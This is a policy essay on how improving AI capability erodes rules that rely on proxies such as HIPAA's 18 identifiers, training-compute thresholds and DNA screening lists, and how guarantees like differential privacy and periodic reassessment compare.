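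A defender can fix most of a program's flaws and still leave an attacker very likely to find one. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, the defender finds and fixes 90, and an attacker has an even chance of finding each of the other ten. The chance that the attacker finds none is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The defender would have to fix 99 flaws to raise that chance to one in two.

That calculation assumes the two sides find flaws independently. If they use the same model, the attacker will tend to find flaws the defender has already fixed, and the remaining flaws will be ones the model misses. Searching first is then a large advantage, which is the best argument for giving defenders a new model before everyone else. OpenAI announced a trial of "trusted access" for cybersecurity work along with its first High rating. The defenders' advantage lasts only until attackers get a better model,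 so defenders have to repeat the search with each new one.

Defenders also have to install the fixes. Suppose attackers used to need 20 days to exploit a flaw after its fix came out, and a hospital takes 14 days to install it, which left six days to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the hospital is exposed for 13 days, even though its staff work as fast as before. The NCSC's advice to update within hours makes sense on these numbers, but a hospital can't restart its equipment whenever a fix arrives, and it has to check that the fix won't break anything.

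NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* says that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers but can still do a lot with it. Part of the difference is that an attacker's agent that fails can try another target, while a defender's agent that shuts down the wrong server may cause the damage an attacker wanted.

So the gains from AI defence will probably be uneven. Large software companies can search their own code with the best models and send fixes to everyone, and they may well end up safer. Organisations that run old systems on small budgets will benefit later, if at all. Google cites the potential for automated defence as a reason not to recommend more than level 2+ for models that greatly help attackers. That potential is real, but a thief could use stolen weights the same day, while many of the networks at risk still lack basic updates.

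## Replacing ability with a list or a number

Uplift trials and simulated networks are slow and expensive, and two honest assessors can still disagree about the results. Lawmakers can avoid much of this work by basing a rule on a proxy, something countable that usually accompanies the ability they are worried about.

| Rule | What it counts | What the count stands for |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Safe Harbor | 18 kinds of identifier | How easily someone could identify a patient |
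| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ training operations | Capabilities on a par with the most advanced models |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ training operations | The potential to contribute to a catastrophe |
| Pathogen lists and DNA screening | Named organisms, toxins and genetic sequences | How much harm a biological material could do |

Applying a rule based on a list or a number takes little or no judgement about what an attacker could do. But the same number can come to correspond to a different level of ability.

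### Eighteen identifiers

Safe Harbor is easy to follow for a table, because someone deletes or shortens the listed columns and an auditor can check whether that was done. Jiang and colleagues say that Sweeney's work on linking tables to public records directly influenced the rule, and the list is suited to preventing that kind of attack.

Identifiers in clinical notes are scattered through sentences, and software has to find them. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test in which one trained model found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. Two hospitals could therefore apply the same list and leave very different numbers of names in their notes, and someone would have to read the notes to check.

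Even removing every listed identifier leaves a description of the patient. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a note without a birth date or ZIP code still mentions that the patient is pregnant and loves dressage. A reader can infer that she is of childbearing age and probably lives in a wealthy area.

The researchers measured how much of this indirect information remained in New York hospital notes after removing the listed identifiers. Their model predicted the patient's sex, which isn't on the list, from these notes with more than 99.7% accuracy. It also predicted the patient's borough, scored on a scale where guessing earns 50 and perfect prediction earns 100. The model scored 58.6 from the diagnosis alone, 78.4 from the notes without identifiers and 82.8 from the original notes. Removing the identifiers therefore lowered its score by only about 4 of the 33 points it had earned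 above guessing.

The scores show that removing what is on the list leaves most of the indirect clues in place, and language models are good at using such clues. But Jiang and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the vast majority of the re-identification risk comes from content that hospitals consider safe to share. The original notes contain names, so someone who stole them could identify patients without having to predict their boroughs.

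The best attack in that study picked the right patient 0.34% of the time, 26 times the 0.013% in the older test of Safe Harbor that Barth-Jones described. The two figures don't establish a trend, because the older team used a real commercial database, while Jiang and colleagues assumed a complete one. A fair comparison would give a current AI agent the older team's records and database.

Safe Harbor also doesn't set a re-identification rate above which notes stop qualifying as de-identified. Even if attackers could identify 5% of patients, a hospital that had removed the same 18 kinds of identifier would still comply, unless it actually knew that the remaining information could identify someone.

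The last entry on the list, "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code", is less rigid than the others. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* argues that it includes details such as the name of a specialist hospital. A court could perhaps read it broadly enough to cover a revealing combination of diagnosis and hobby. Hospitals would then have to judge what an attacker could work out from each note, which the list otherwise makes unnecessary.

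### Operations used in training

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total, according to the official text of *Article 51* on the AI Act Service Desk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the limit, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

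Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* lists the extra duties for these models. Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the models secure and test them, including with simulated attacks. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

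California's limit is ten times higher. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that it counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The main requirements are that developers publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that only developers that also have annual revenues above $500 million must publish a framework.

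Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the best available measure for choosing which models deserve closer scrutiny. It correlates with ability and risk, and outsiders can verify it. It is also available early, because developers have to plan large training runs in advance, whereas an uplift trial can't begin until there is a model to test.

The think tank CERRE (2025) criticizes the EU's reliance on limits based on a single measure as a departure from technologically neutral law, which would apply the same way however a developer built its model. This departure matters more as developers find other ways to reach the same ability.

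### Cheaper training

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, divide the falling cost of training into two parts. Let i be the money a developer spends on computing, b the number of operations this buys, and p the performance of the resulting model. Then

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b),

where f_h depends on the price of hardware and f_a on the efficiency of the algorithms. Both improve over time. In 2017, training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5.

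The laws set their limit on the number of operations used in training. Cheaper hardware lets more developers afford a training run above that limit, while better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations and stay below it. For the image task, the number of operations needed to reach the same performance halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

Suppose a model with some dangerous ability takes just over 10²⁶ operations to train today, and the number needed halves each year.

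| Years from now | Operations needed | Above the EU limit? | Above California's limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Just over 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 4 | 6 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 5 | 3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

Neither limit covers the model trained in the fifth year, though it is as dangerous as the first one. The EU limit stops covering such models after about 3.3 years.

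The decline may well be faster for AI in general. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, an ability that requires 10²⁶ operations would require only 10²⁵ in about two years, and at the high end in seven months. This range is too wide to base a schedule on.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, is a real counterpart to the last row of the table. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives its training compute as 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the EU limit.

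Pilz and colleagues still see a use for oversight of the largest training runs. Better algorithms also help the companies that spend most, so those companies will usually be the first to reach a new dangerous ability. A compute limit can cover that first model even if it misses the cheaper ones that follow, and this gives society some time to prepare. The cheaper models still matter, especially if the earlier ones had good safeguards, because a cheaper model may then be the first that attackers can use freely.

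The number of models above the limits is growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation, of about 30 public models above 10²⁵ operations in April 2025 and two above 10²⁶. The paper's own median forecasts for the end of 2028 were 165 and 81. These are not forecasts of how many models will be regulated, since some will never reach the EU market and companies may change their plans to avoid the rules.

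A fixed limit can therefore both cover many ordinary models and miss an efficient dangerous one. Raising or lowering the limit makes one of these errors worse. A limit of 10²⁴ would have covered DeepSeek-V3, but it would also have covered 50 to 100 models in mid-2025, according to the proposed international agreement.

### Ability that the count misses

A developer can also add ability without adding much to the compute count. One method is distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation, fine-tuning and training spread across reporting boundaries as possible ways around compute limits. It adds that no regulator has an independent technical way to check the compute developers report. This weakens Heim and Koessler's argument that outsiders can verify the compute count. They could in principle, but for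 now they mostly have to trust the developer.

Another gap is inference, the computing a model does when somebody uses it. A model may solve harder problems if it spends longer on each one, as the re-identification tests with high reasoning effort suggest. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the EU Act does not cover inference compute, and neither did President Biden's now-revoked executive order, which required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Two companies could give the same model very different amounts of computing time and get very different abilities from it, but the count of training operations would be the same for both.

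Some specialised models need so little compute that no plausible limit would cover them. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, or one hundred-thousandth of the EU limit. They warn that similar biological design tools could help someone develop a weapon. A limit low enough to cover such tools would also cover a vast number of harmless programs, so preventing misuse of the tools requires other measures.

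### Lists of organisms and sequences

One such protection is control over biological materials. The United States restricts who may possess certain named pathogens and toxins. Companies that make DNA to order also use software to screen for sequences linked to known dangers. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls the synthesis stage a "key choke point" because it is where a digital design becomes physical material.

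A list of names makes clear what laboratories may keep. It works as a measure of danger as long as dangerous things resemble those already on the list. AI tools that design proteins weaken this assumption because they can propose a protein that might do the same thing as a listed one despite having a different sequence.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used open-source AI to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and submitted them to four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. Thousands of the variants passed undetected.

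The team then worked with screening providers on a fix. According to GlobalSpec, a trade publication, the providers updated their threat databases and adjusted their software, and in a second trial the tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. The test took place entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the variants would work as real proteins. The result is good evidence of a weakness in screening, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone could have exploited it to make a weapon.

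The repair was possible because the list of dangers is separate from the method of matching orders against it, so companies could improve the matching without waiting for a government to name new organisms. HIPAA's list is harder to repair this way. Better software can find more identifiers of the 18 listed kinds, but it doesn't require a hospital to remove a clue that isn't on the list.

Improved matching still relies on known proteins. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting new proteins of concern, which people could create by accident or on purpose, would be a significant future challenge. Screening for those would require software that estimates what a protein does, so screeners would again be judging ability rather than checking a list.

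### Keeping the count up to date

US law requires the federal health department to review its list of controlled pathogens and toxins at least every two years. The reviews have led to changes, including a 2012 revision that added and removed entries. Safe Harbor has no comparable review schedule. The health department published the rule in 2000, and its list still has 18 entries in 2026, although its writers could hardly have planned for software that can read millions of notes.

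SB 1047, the bill that preceded SB 53, would have let a new state body set the compute threshold from 2027, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the governor vetoed it. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to pass them. The definitions may therefore not change every year, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as "to be updated annually". The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

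The European Commission has the strongest duty to act. Article 51 requires it to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, without a new law. Yet the official text of 27 July 2026 still has the original threshold of 10²⁵.

The Commission has known about the problem since at least spring 2025, when its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told Pinsent Masons that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold and that DeepSeek had shown "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". That July, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. In October, an outside study for the Commission's research centre,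 by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed regular reviews. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). But in April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months.

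The delay is partly understandable, because a company planning a year-long project needs to know which rules will apply at the end of it. The Commission can also cover an efficient model without changing the number, by designating the model individually. To do that, however, it has to notice the model and then assess what it can do.

An automatic formula would avoid the delay. Kumar and Manning examine one that would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They expect it to capture a fairly stable 14 to 16 new models a year, which would make a regulator's workload predictable. But if the largest run grows fourfold each year, the limit rises 64-fold in three years, and a model covered at the start can fall far below it without becoming any safer.

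A formula that follows a fixed level of danger would instead lower the limit. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability halves each year, the limit has to fall to an eighth of its original value over the same three years, and the number of models above it will keep growing. The first formula fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which refers to the most advanced models, while the second would do more to keep a known danger under regulation. France and Germany's request for a higher limit and the worry about DeepSeek reflect the same disagreement about what the limit should measure.

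## Definitions that hold whatever the attacker can do

A list of identifiers or a compute limit becomes a worse guide to ability as technology improves. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, avoids this problem because it limits how much anybody can learn from the inclusion of one person's data in a publication, whatever their skill, computing power or outside information. The publisher achieves this by adding carefully chosen randomness to the results.

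### The definition

Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset without one person's records. Let M be the mechanism, meaning the randomised procedure that turns the data into something to publish. M is differentially private if, for every such pair (taken in either order) and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ.

Pr[M(D) in S] is the probability that the published result belongs to S. The number ε (epsilon) limits how far one person's data can change that probability. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, one person's data can make any result at most e (about 2.72) times as likely.

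δ (delta) allows some chance that this limit fails, and that chance has to be tiny. A mechanism that published each person's full record with probability one in a million would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001. In a dataset of a million people, it would still expose one person on average.

### Adding noise to a count

A hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain disease. One patient can change the count by at most 1. The hospital adds noise from a Laplace distribution, in which the probability density of an error x is proportional to e^(−ε|x|), so small errors are more likely than large ones.

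If the true count is 40 with a patient called Anna and 39 without her, a published figure of 42 has an error of 2 if she is included and 3 if she is not. An error of 2 is e^(−2ε)/e^(−3ε), or e^ε, times as likely as an error of 3. No published figure gives a larger ratio, so the mechanism meets the definition with δ = 0. When ε is 1, the error is at most 3 in either direction about 95% of the time.

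The ratio also limits how much the published figure can change an attacker's beliefs. An attacker who knows every other patient might think there is a 1% chance that Anna is in the count, or odds of 1 to 99. The figure can multiply those odds by at most 2.72, which raises the probability to at most 2.7%. An attacker who starts at 50% can reach at most 73%.

A better AI model doesn't change these numbers, because any analysis of the published figure stays within the same limit. The attacker's cost c(t) in the effort test could fall to zero without weakening the protection. The hospital still has to keep the noise unpredictable and the original records safe.

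Repeated releases weaken the protection, because the values of ε add up. If the hospital published the same count a hundred times with fresh noise each time, anyone could average the results and get almost the exact number. A publisher therefore has to fix a total ε, often called a privacy budget, and divide it among everything it releases. If the total is 1 and the publisher divides it equally among ten figures, each figure has an ε of 0.1.

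| ε | Highest belief an attacker can reach from 1% | Standard deviation of the error in one count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 14 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.14 |

The ε values add up even if publishers don't know about each other. In the earlier example, two hospitals' k-anonymised tables together revealed that a woman had diabetes. If each hospital had instead published with ε = 1, her combined ε would have been 2. But nobody enforces a limit on the total across organisations, so a person who appears in a hundred publications has only a weak overall guarantee.

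### A mathematical version of singling out

Recital 26 of the GDPR gives singling out as an example of a way to identify a person. Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, turned that phrase into a condition that mathematicians can prove or disprove. An attacker isolates a person by using the published data to write a description that fits exactly one row of the original data.

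An attacker can often isolate someone by guessing, so isolation alone isn't evidence of a leak. Among 365 random people, the chance that exactly one was born on 15 March is (364/365)³⁶⁴, or about 37%. A guess as specific as "a Dutch-speaking concert pianist born on 15 March" would almost never isolate anyone, because it would probably match no one in the group. Cohen and Nissim therefore count an attack as singling out only if it succeeds much more often than guessing would with an equally specific description.

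They proved that k-anonymity, which hides each person among at least k similar records, fails this test under mild assumptions. For example, a table with k = 5 might describe a group of five people so precisely that hardly anyone else in the population would fit. The attacker adds to that description a condition that each member has a one in five chance of meeting, such as a birthday in a particular 73-day period. The chance that exactly one of the five meets it is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 41%. Without the table, a guess that specific would almost never succeed.

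Differential privacy protects against singling out. To single somebody out, an attacker has to learn something that is true of the dataset but not of the population it came from, and differential privacy limits how much of that a publication can reveal. In their 2014 guidance, European regulators had concluded nearly the opposite, that k-anonymity removed the risk of singling out and that differential privacy "may not".

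Passing the test isn't enough to make data anonymous, and Cohen and Nissim present it only as a necessary condition. A single exact count passes, but enough exact counts together can let an attacker single somebody out almost with certainty. A regulator that approved each release separately could therefore approve releases that fail the test when combined.

Data that fails the test may not be personal in law. The EDPB requires an attacker's answer to be reliable enough to treat someone differently, and a 41% chance of having isolated an unknown person may not be reliable enough. The first of the EDPB's three criteria also concerns unique combinations in the published data, whereas Cohen and Nissim's attack isolates a row in the original data.

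The EDPB's 2026 draft contains a comparison much like the one in differential privacy. It checks whether an inference still works without the person's records, and is written in footnote 43 as a comparison of A(D) with A(D′), where A is the anonymisation process. According to footnote 44, an inference should produce a "significantly different" belief before the published data counts as relating to the person.

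The EDPB gives no number for "significantly", and ε could supply one. A publisher that used ε = 0.1 could prove that a 1% suspicion about anyone in the data would never rise above 1.1%. With ε = 5, the same suspicion could reach 60%, and the publisher would find it much harder to argue that the increase was not significant. Differential privacy also covers every person and every possible inference, while someone who applies the footnote checks one inference at a time.

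### The US census

The error doesn't grow with the count. A typical error of 14 hardly matters when a city has 100,000 pensioners, but it makes a village's count of 20 almost useless. The United States Census Bureau has to publish figures for places of both sizes.

For the 2010 census, the Census Bureau swapped some location details between records, then published totals for each census block, which can have just one resident. It later found that it could work backwards from the totals to individual records. Suppose the tables for a three-person block list the ages 8, 38 and 41, count one male and two females, and give the male median age as 41. Each table looks harmless, but together they show that the male is 41 and the females are 8 and 38.

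*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) compares ways to prevent this and concludes that, of the available options, only the differentially private system used in 2020 stopped the attack and kept the figures accurate enough for drawing electoral districts. Even under that system, the Bureau made a policy decision to publish some figures exactly and leave them out of its calculation of privacy loss, as Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022) explain in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*.

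Critics, several of them cited in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022), examined how much of the attack's success came from chance, the same problem as the guessed birthday. They also argued that the noise caused disproportionate errors for rural and non-white populations. This objection is serious, but the errors are hard to compare with those of earlier censuses because, according to *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (2020), the Bureau had never released details of how much its older methods distorted the data.

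On 4 June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to published statistics. Under the order, they are to publish less detail instead, for example by rounding, and may withhold figures as a last resort. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban includes swapping, so the Bureau can't return to its 2010 method. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, say the order moves protection closer to the standards of the 1980 census.

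The order makes accuracy a primary objective. North Carolina's state budget office, NC OSBM (2026), reports that officials have also said noise erodes trust because the techniques are hard to explain. APDU, an association of people who use public data, responds in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding.

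Either side can be right, depending on the privacy budget. Rounding to the nearest ten gives a typical error of 2.9, about twice that of noise with ε = 1. But a census has to divide its budget among very many figures, so each gets a smaller ε, and at ε = 0.1 the typical error from noise is about five times that from rounding. Rounding is also easier to explain, because the error is never more than five.

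But rounding gives no general guarantee. If an attacker knows which 14 people in a town have some condition and is unsure only about a fifteenth, they can find out from whether the rounded count is 10 or 20. Rounding protects people only if nobody has that kind of knowledge, and AI is making it easier to gather. The government may reasonably prefer more accurate figures to a stronger guarantee, but it has gone back to methods that depend on what attackers can find out.

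The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, blamed the order for an indefinite delay to the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, which the Bureau had announced in August. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working to release the survey's five-year estimates in January 2027. Small places will probably also lose most under the new rules, since the Bureau accepts that its remaining methods can remove detail about them. Kansas alone has 33 counties with fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, according to APDU.

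### The choice of ε and the problem of text

Someone has to choose ε by deciding how much privacy a more accurate figure is worth, just as the drafter of an effort test has to decide what "disproportionate" means. Unlike the effort test, an ε of 1 gives the same protection in 2036 as in 2026.

The limits in the table are for an attacker who already knows everyone else's data. Most attackers know far less, so a release with a large ε, such as 10, may still protect people well in practice. But the publisher would then be relying on the attackers' ignorance, which differential privacy is supposed to make unnecessary.

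Free text is harder to protect, because adding a small amount of noise doesn't work for a doctor's note. If a note about Anna's unusual reaction to a drug could appear only with her records, its probability under D′ is zero. The definition then limits its probability under D to e^ε × 0 + δ = δ. A differentially private release will therefore almost never contain a detail that only one person's records could supply.

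A hospital could publish statistics from thousands of notes, or train a model under differential privacy to write artificial ones. Either would preserve common patterns but lose rare cases, which may be why a researcher wanted the notes. The same applies to Anthropic's interviews and the comments in the SRB case. Differential privacy is least useful for detailed personal text, where language models have most increased the risk of exposure.

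### Encryption

Most encryption has no guarantee of this kind. Cryptographers consider a system secure if the best attack they know would take more computing than any attacker could do, but they usually can't prove that no better attack exists. In the notation of the effort test, they choose a key that makes c(t) much larger than B, but a new discovery can suddenly reduce c(t).

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how the company's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find a stronger attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack cut the estimated work of recovering a key for one version, HAWK-256, from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The model took about 60 hours. Two larger versions remain impractical to attack, but CyberScoop reports that HAWK's keys would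 have to double in size to restore the original security.

Anthropic's results of 30 November concern more important systems: ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards meant to resist quantum computers. Both rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that unreleased Claude models found a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind these standards.

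For some lattice problems, the number of operations the attack needs grows roughly like n^(log n), where n is the size of the lattice's structured components. This is much slower than exponential growth. Ignoring constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises 2ⁿ from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹², but raises n^(log₂ n) only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹.

However, the constants are enormous. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than older attacks need. The standards also gain strength by adding components rather than by increasing n. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise says that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

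Even so, the group thinks it is reasonable to expect a better attack soon, though not necessarily one that threatens the standards. It recommends choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining systems based on different mathematics, and making each system easy to replace. These precautions are necessary because the standards have no proof like the one for the hospital's count.

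Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without the special structure. The group treats this, along with some new theoretical results, as meaningful evidence that systems based on these lattices are secure. Cryptographers have always relied on failed attacks as evidence. A failure by a very capable model is stronger evidence than a failure by a weak one, but it doesn't rule out that a later model will find an attack.

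Encryption already in use may be affected too. On 2 December, US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries about some of it (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Britain's NCSC confirmed a valid new discovery but saw no immediate threat (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Neither government named the algorithms.

This uncertainty also affects data protection. The EDPB tells assessors to consider whether someone who holds encrypted data could decrypt it without the key, for example through cryptanalysis. If a company's file is anonymous only because it is encrypted, it could become personal data when a researcher publishes a better attack.

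### A counterpart for weapons and hacking

A rule on weapons could copy the form of differential privacy by requiring p₁ ≤ e^ε p₀ for every possible user, where p₁ and p₀ are that user's chances of completing an attack with and without the model. The rule would cover both novices and experts, so nobody would have to decide which was the relevant actor.

But no developer could prove that a model met this rule. A publisher knows the exact probabilities in the definition of differential privacy because it chose the noise. Someone's chance of making a weapon depends on their skill, money, materials and luck, which no theorem covers. A trial can estimate the chances for 153 volunteers, but not for everyone who might use the model.

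A deeper obstacle is that a model would be safe but useless if it left everyone's abilities nearly unchanged, because an answer to a scientific question is useful for what it enables the reader to do. The hospital's count, by contrast, is useful even though it would be nearly the same without Anna, since its readers don't need to know about her.

Training the model under differential privacy wouldn't solve this. The model would behave almost the same with or without any single document, but dangerous knowledge seldom comes from just one. At ε = 0.1 per document, a thousand documents on the same subject have a combined ε of 100, which offers effectively no protection. Differential privacy lets a model learn what many records have in common, and that includes most of the biology a weapons rule would have to restrict.

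Software comes closer, because programmers can sometimes prove that a program has no flaw of a certain kind, such as writing outside its own memory. Such a proof holds against every attacker, but it covers only that program and the failures the programmers thought to define. An intruder may still get in through another program or by tricking an employee. The operator of a power grid could demand such proofs for its most important components, but an AI developer has no comparable way to prove that a model can't break into existing networks.

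### Limits on the probability of harm

Without a proof, a rule could still limit the harm itself. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) uses "risk threshold" to mean an unacceptable level of risk, expressed as a number and based on the likelihood and severity of an outcome. For example, a law might require that a model create no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people.

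Such a limit would not loosen when a rival released a more dangerous model. The same limit would require stronger safeguards if attackers became more capable, and allow weaker ones if hospitals or DNA screening improved. Regulators could also add up risks, as a publisher adds up ε. If ten companies each created an independent 0.1% risk, the combined risk would be about 1%, so a government could set a total and divide it among them. The total would limit the accumulation of small increases, which marginal risk can hide.

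The Forum agrees that a risk threshold measures risk most directly, but considers it difficult to apply reliably. An assessor might estimate that between 10 and 1,000 people a year would try to misuse a model, that 1–10% of them would get past its safeguards, and that 0.01–1% of those would succeed. Multiplying the low figures gives one attack in 100,000 years, and multiplying the high ones gives one a year. Almost any limit a legislature might choose would fall between these results.

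Experience can't narrow the range much. Airlines can compare their safety targets with the results of millions of flights, but showing with 95% confidence that a model's annual risk was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years of use without a disaster. An estimate would have to rest on assumptions about attackers, and a developer that wanted to release its model would be tempted to choose favourable ones. Capability thresholds measure danger less directly, a compromise the Forum accepts, but an outside tester can at least check the developer's result by running the same model.

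## Reassessment, safety margins and bans on conduct

Guarantees like differential privacy suit few of these cases, so rules that depend on an actor's abilities will remain in use, and somebody has to manage changes in what they cover. The simplest method is to periodically reassess the same data or model.

### Repeating the assessment

Because anonymous data can become personal again, the EDPB considers it good practice to reassess such data periodically, though its 2026 draft sets no interval. A security incident is another reason to reassess if the data was anonymous only because certain information was secret. The organisation may then have to report a personal data breach, even though it believed it held no personal data. Controllers should also keep records of how they anonymised the data and tested the result, which a later assessor could use to repeat the tests with newer tools.

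In footnote 3 of the draft, the EDPB says it does not expect a new assessment from a controller that has already found its dataset anonymous under the regulators' 2014 opinion, although periodic checks are still good practice. These may well be the datasets that most need checking, because the 2014 opinion put too much trust in k-anonymity, at least by Cohen and Nissim's definition, and appeared years before AI agents were available.

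The exception saves organisations a large one-off cost, but the data can still become personal, and the holder is then accountable whether or not it has checked. Under the Court of Justice's *Deutsche Wohnen* judgment, which the EDPB cites on this point, regulators can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement. A company that never checked might argue that it couldn't have known, but a regulator could reply that ignoring years of published attacks is negligent.

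Frequent reassessment also takes a lot of work. *Anonymisation After SRB*, a newsletter post on the draft, welcomes the contextual approach but finds the framework "too operationally burdensome" to simplify the law. Repeating the whole exercise every year would multiply that burden. The final text may differ, since the consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

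### How large a margin

The EDPB also recommends "adequate safety margins" in contextual assessments, so that the result still holds as people's abilities change. It gives no formula, but the effort test suggests one. If the cost of an attack halves every h years, and the attack must stay out of reach for T years, today's cost has to satisfy

c(0) ≥ B × 2^(T/h),

where B is the most the attacker would reasonably spend. If the cost halves every year and the data needs five years of protection, the attack must cost 2⁵, or 32, times the acceptable minimum today. For a recipient who would spend up to €500, that is €16,000. An attack that costs €2,000 today would pass a test without a margin, but its cost would reach the €500 limit in two years.

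| Cost of attack halves every | Margin for 1 year | Margin for 5 years | Margin for 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.4 times | 5.7 times | 1,024 times |
| Year | 2 times | 32 times | About a million times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 1,024 times | About a trillion times |

The answer depends heavily on the halving time, which nobody can forecast well for AI. Costs can also fall suddenly. In the earlier comparison between an investigator and an agent, the price per profile fell from $100 to between $1 and $4. A 25-fold drop, to $4, would use up most of a 32-fold margin, and a 100-fold drop, to $1, would far exceed it.

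A safety margin based on the cost of an attack protects even less against the EDPB's example, a leak that gives an attacker a new dataset to match against. An attack that was impossible before the leak may cost almost nothing afterwards. Removing detail from the data is a more robust margin. If a table gives only years of birth instead of full dates, for example, even someone with a complete list of names would usually find several candidates for each record.

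### Data and weights that nobody can recall

A five-year margin makes sense if the holder can delete the data or restrict access to it after five years. It makes much less sense for a published file, because other people will have copies. A 20-year-old patient may live for another 60 years. If the cost of an attack halved every year for that long, the margin would have to be a factor of 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, and an attack worth €500 to somebody would today have to cost millions of times the world's annual economic output. The cost would stop falling at some point, but that point could easily be below €500.

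Reassessment has the same weakness. A publisher that discovers the problem can take down its own copy and warn the people in the data, but it can't retrieve copies that others hold. Before publishing, it should therefore ask whether the data would be safe if matching took no money or effort. That test is close to the simplified approach.

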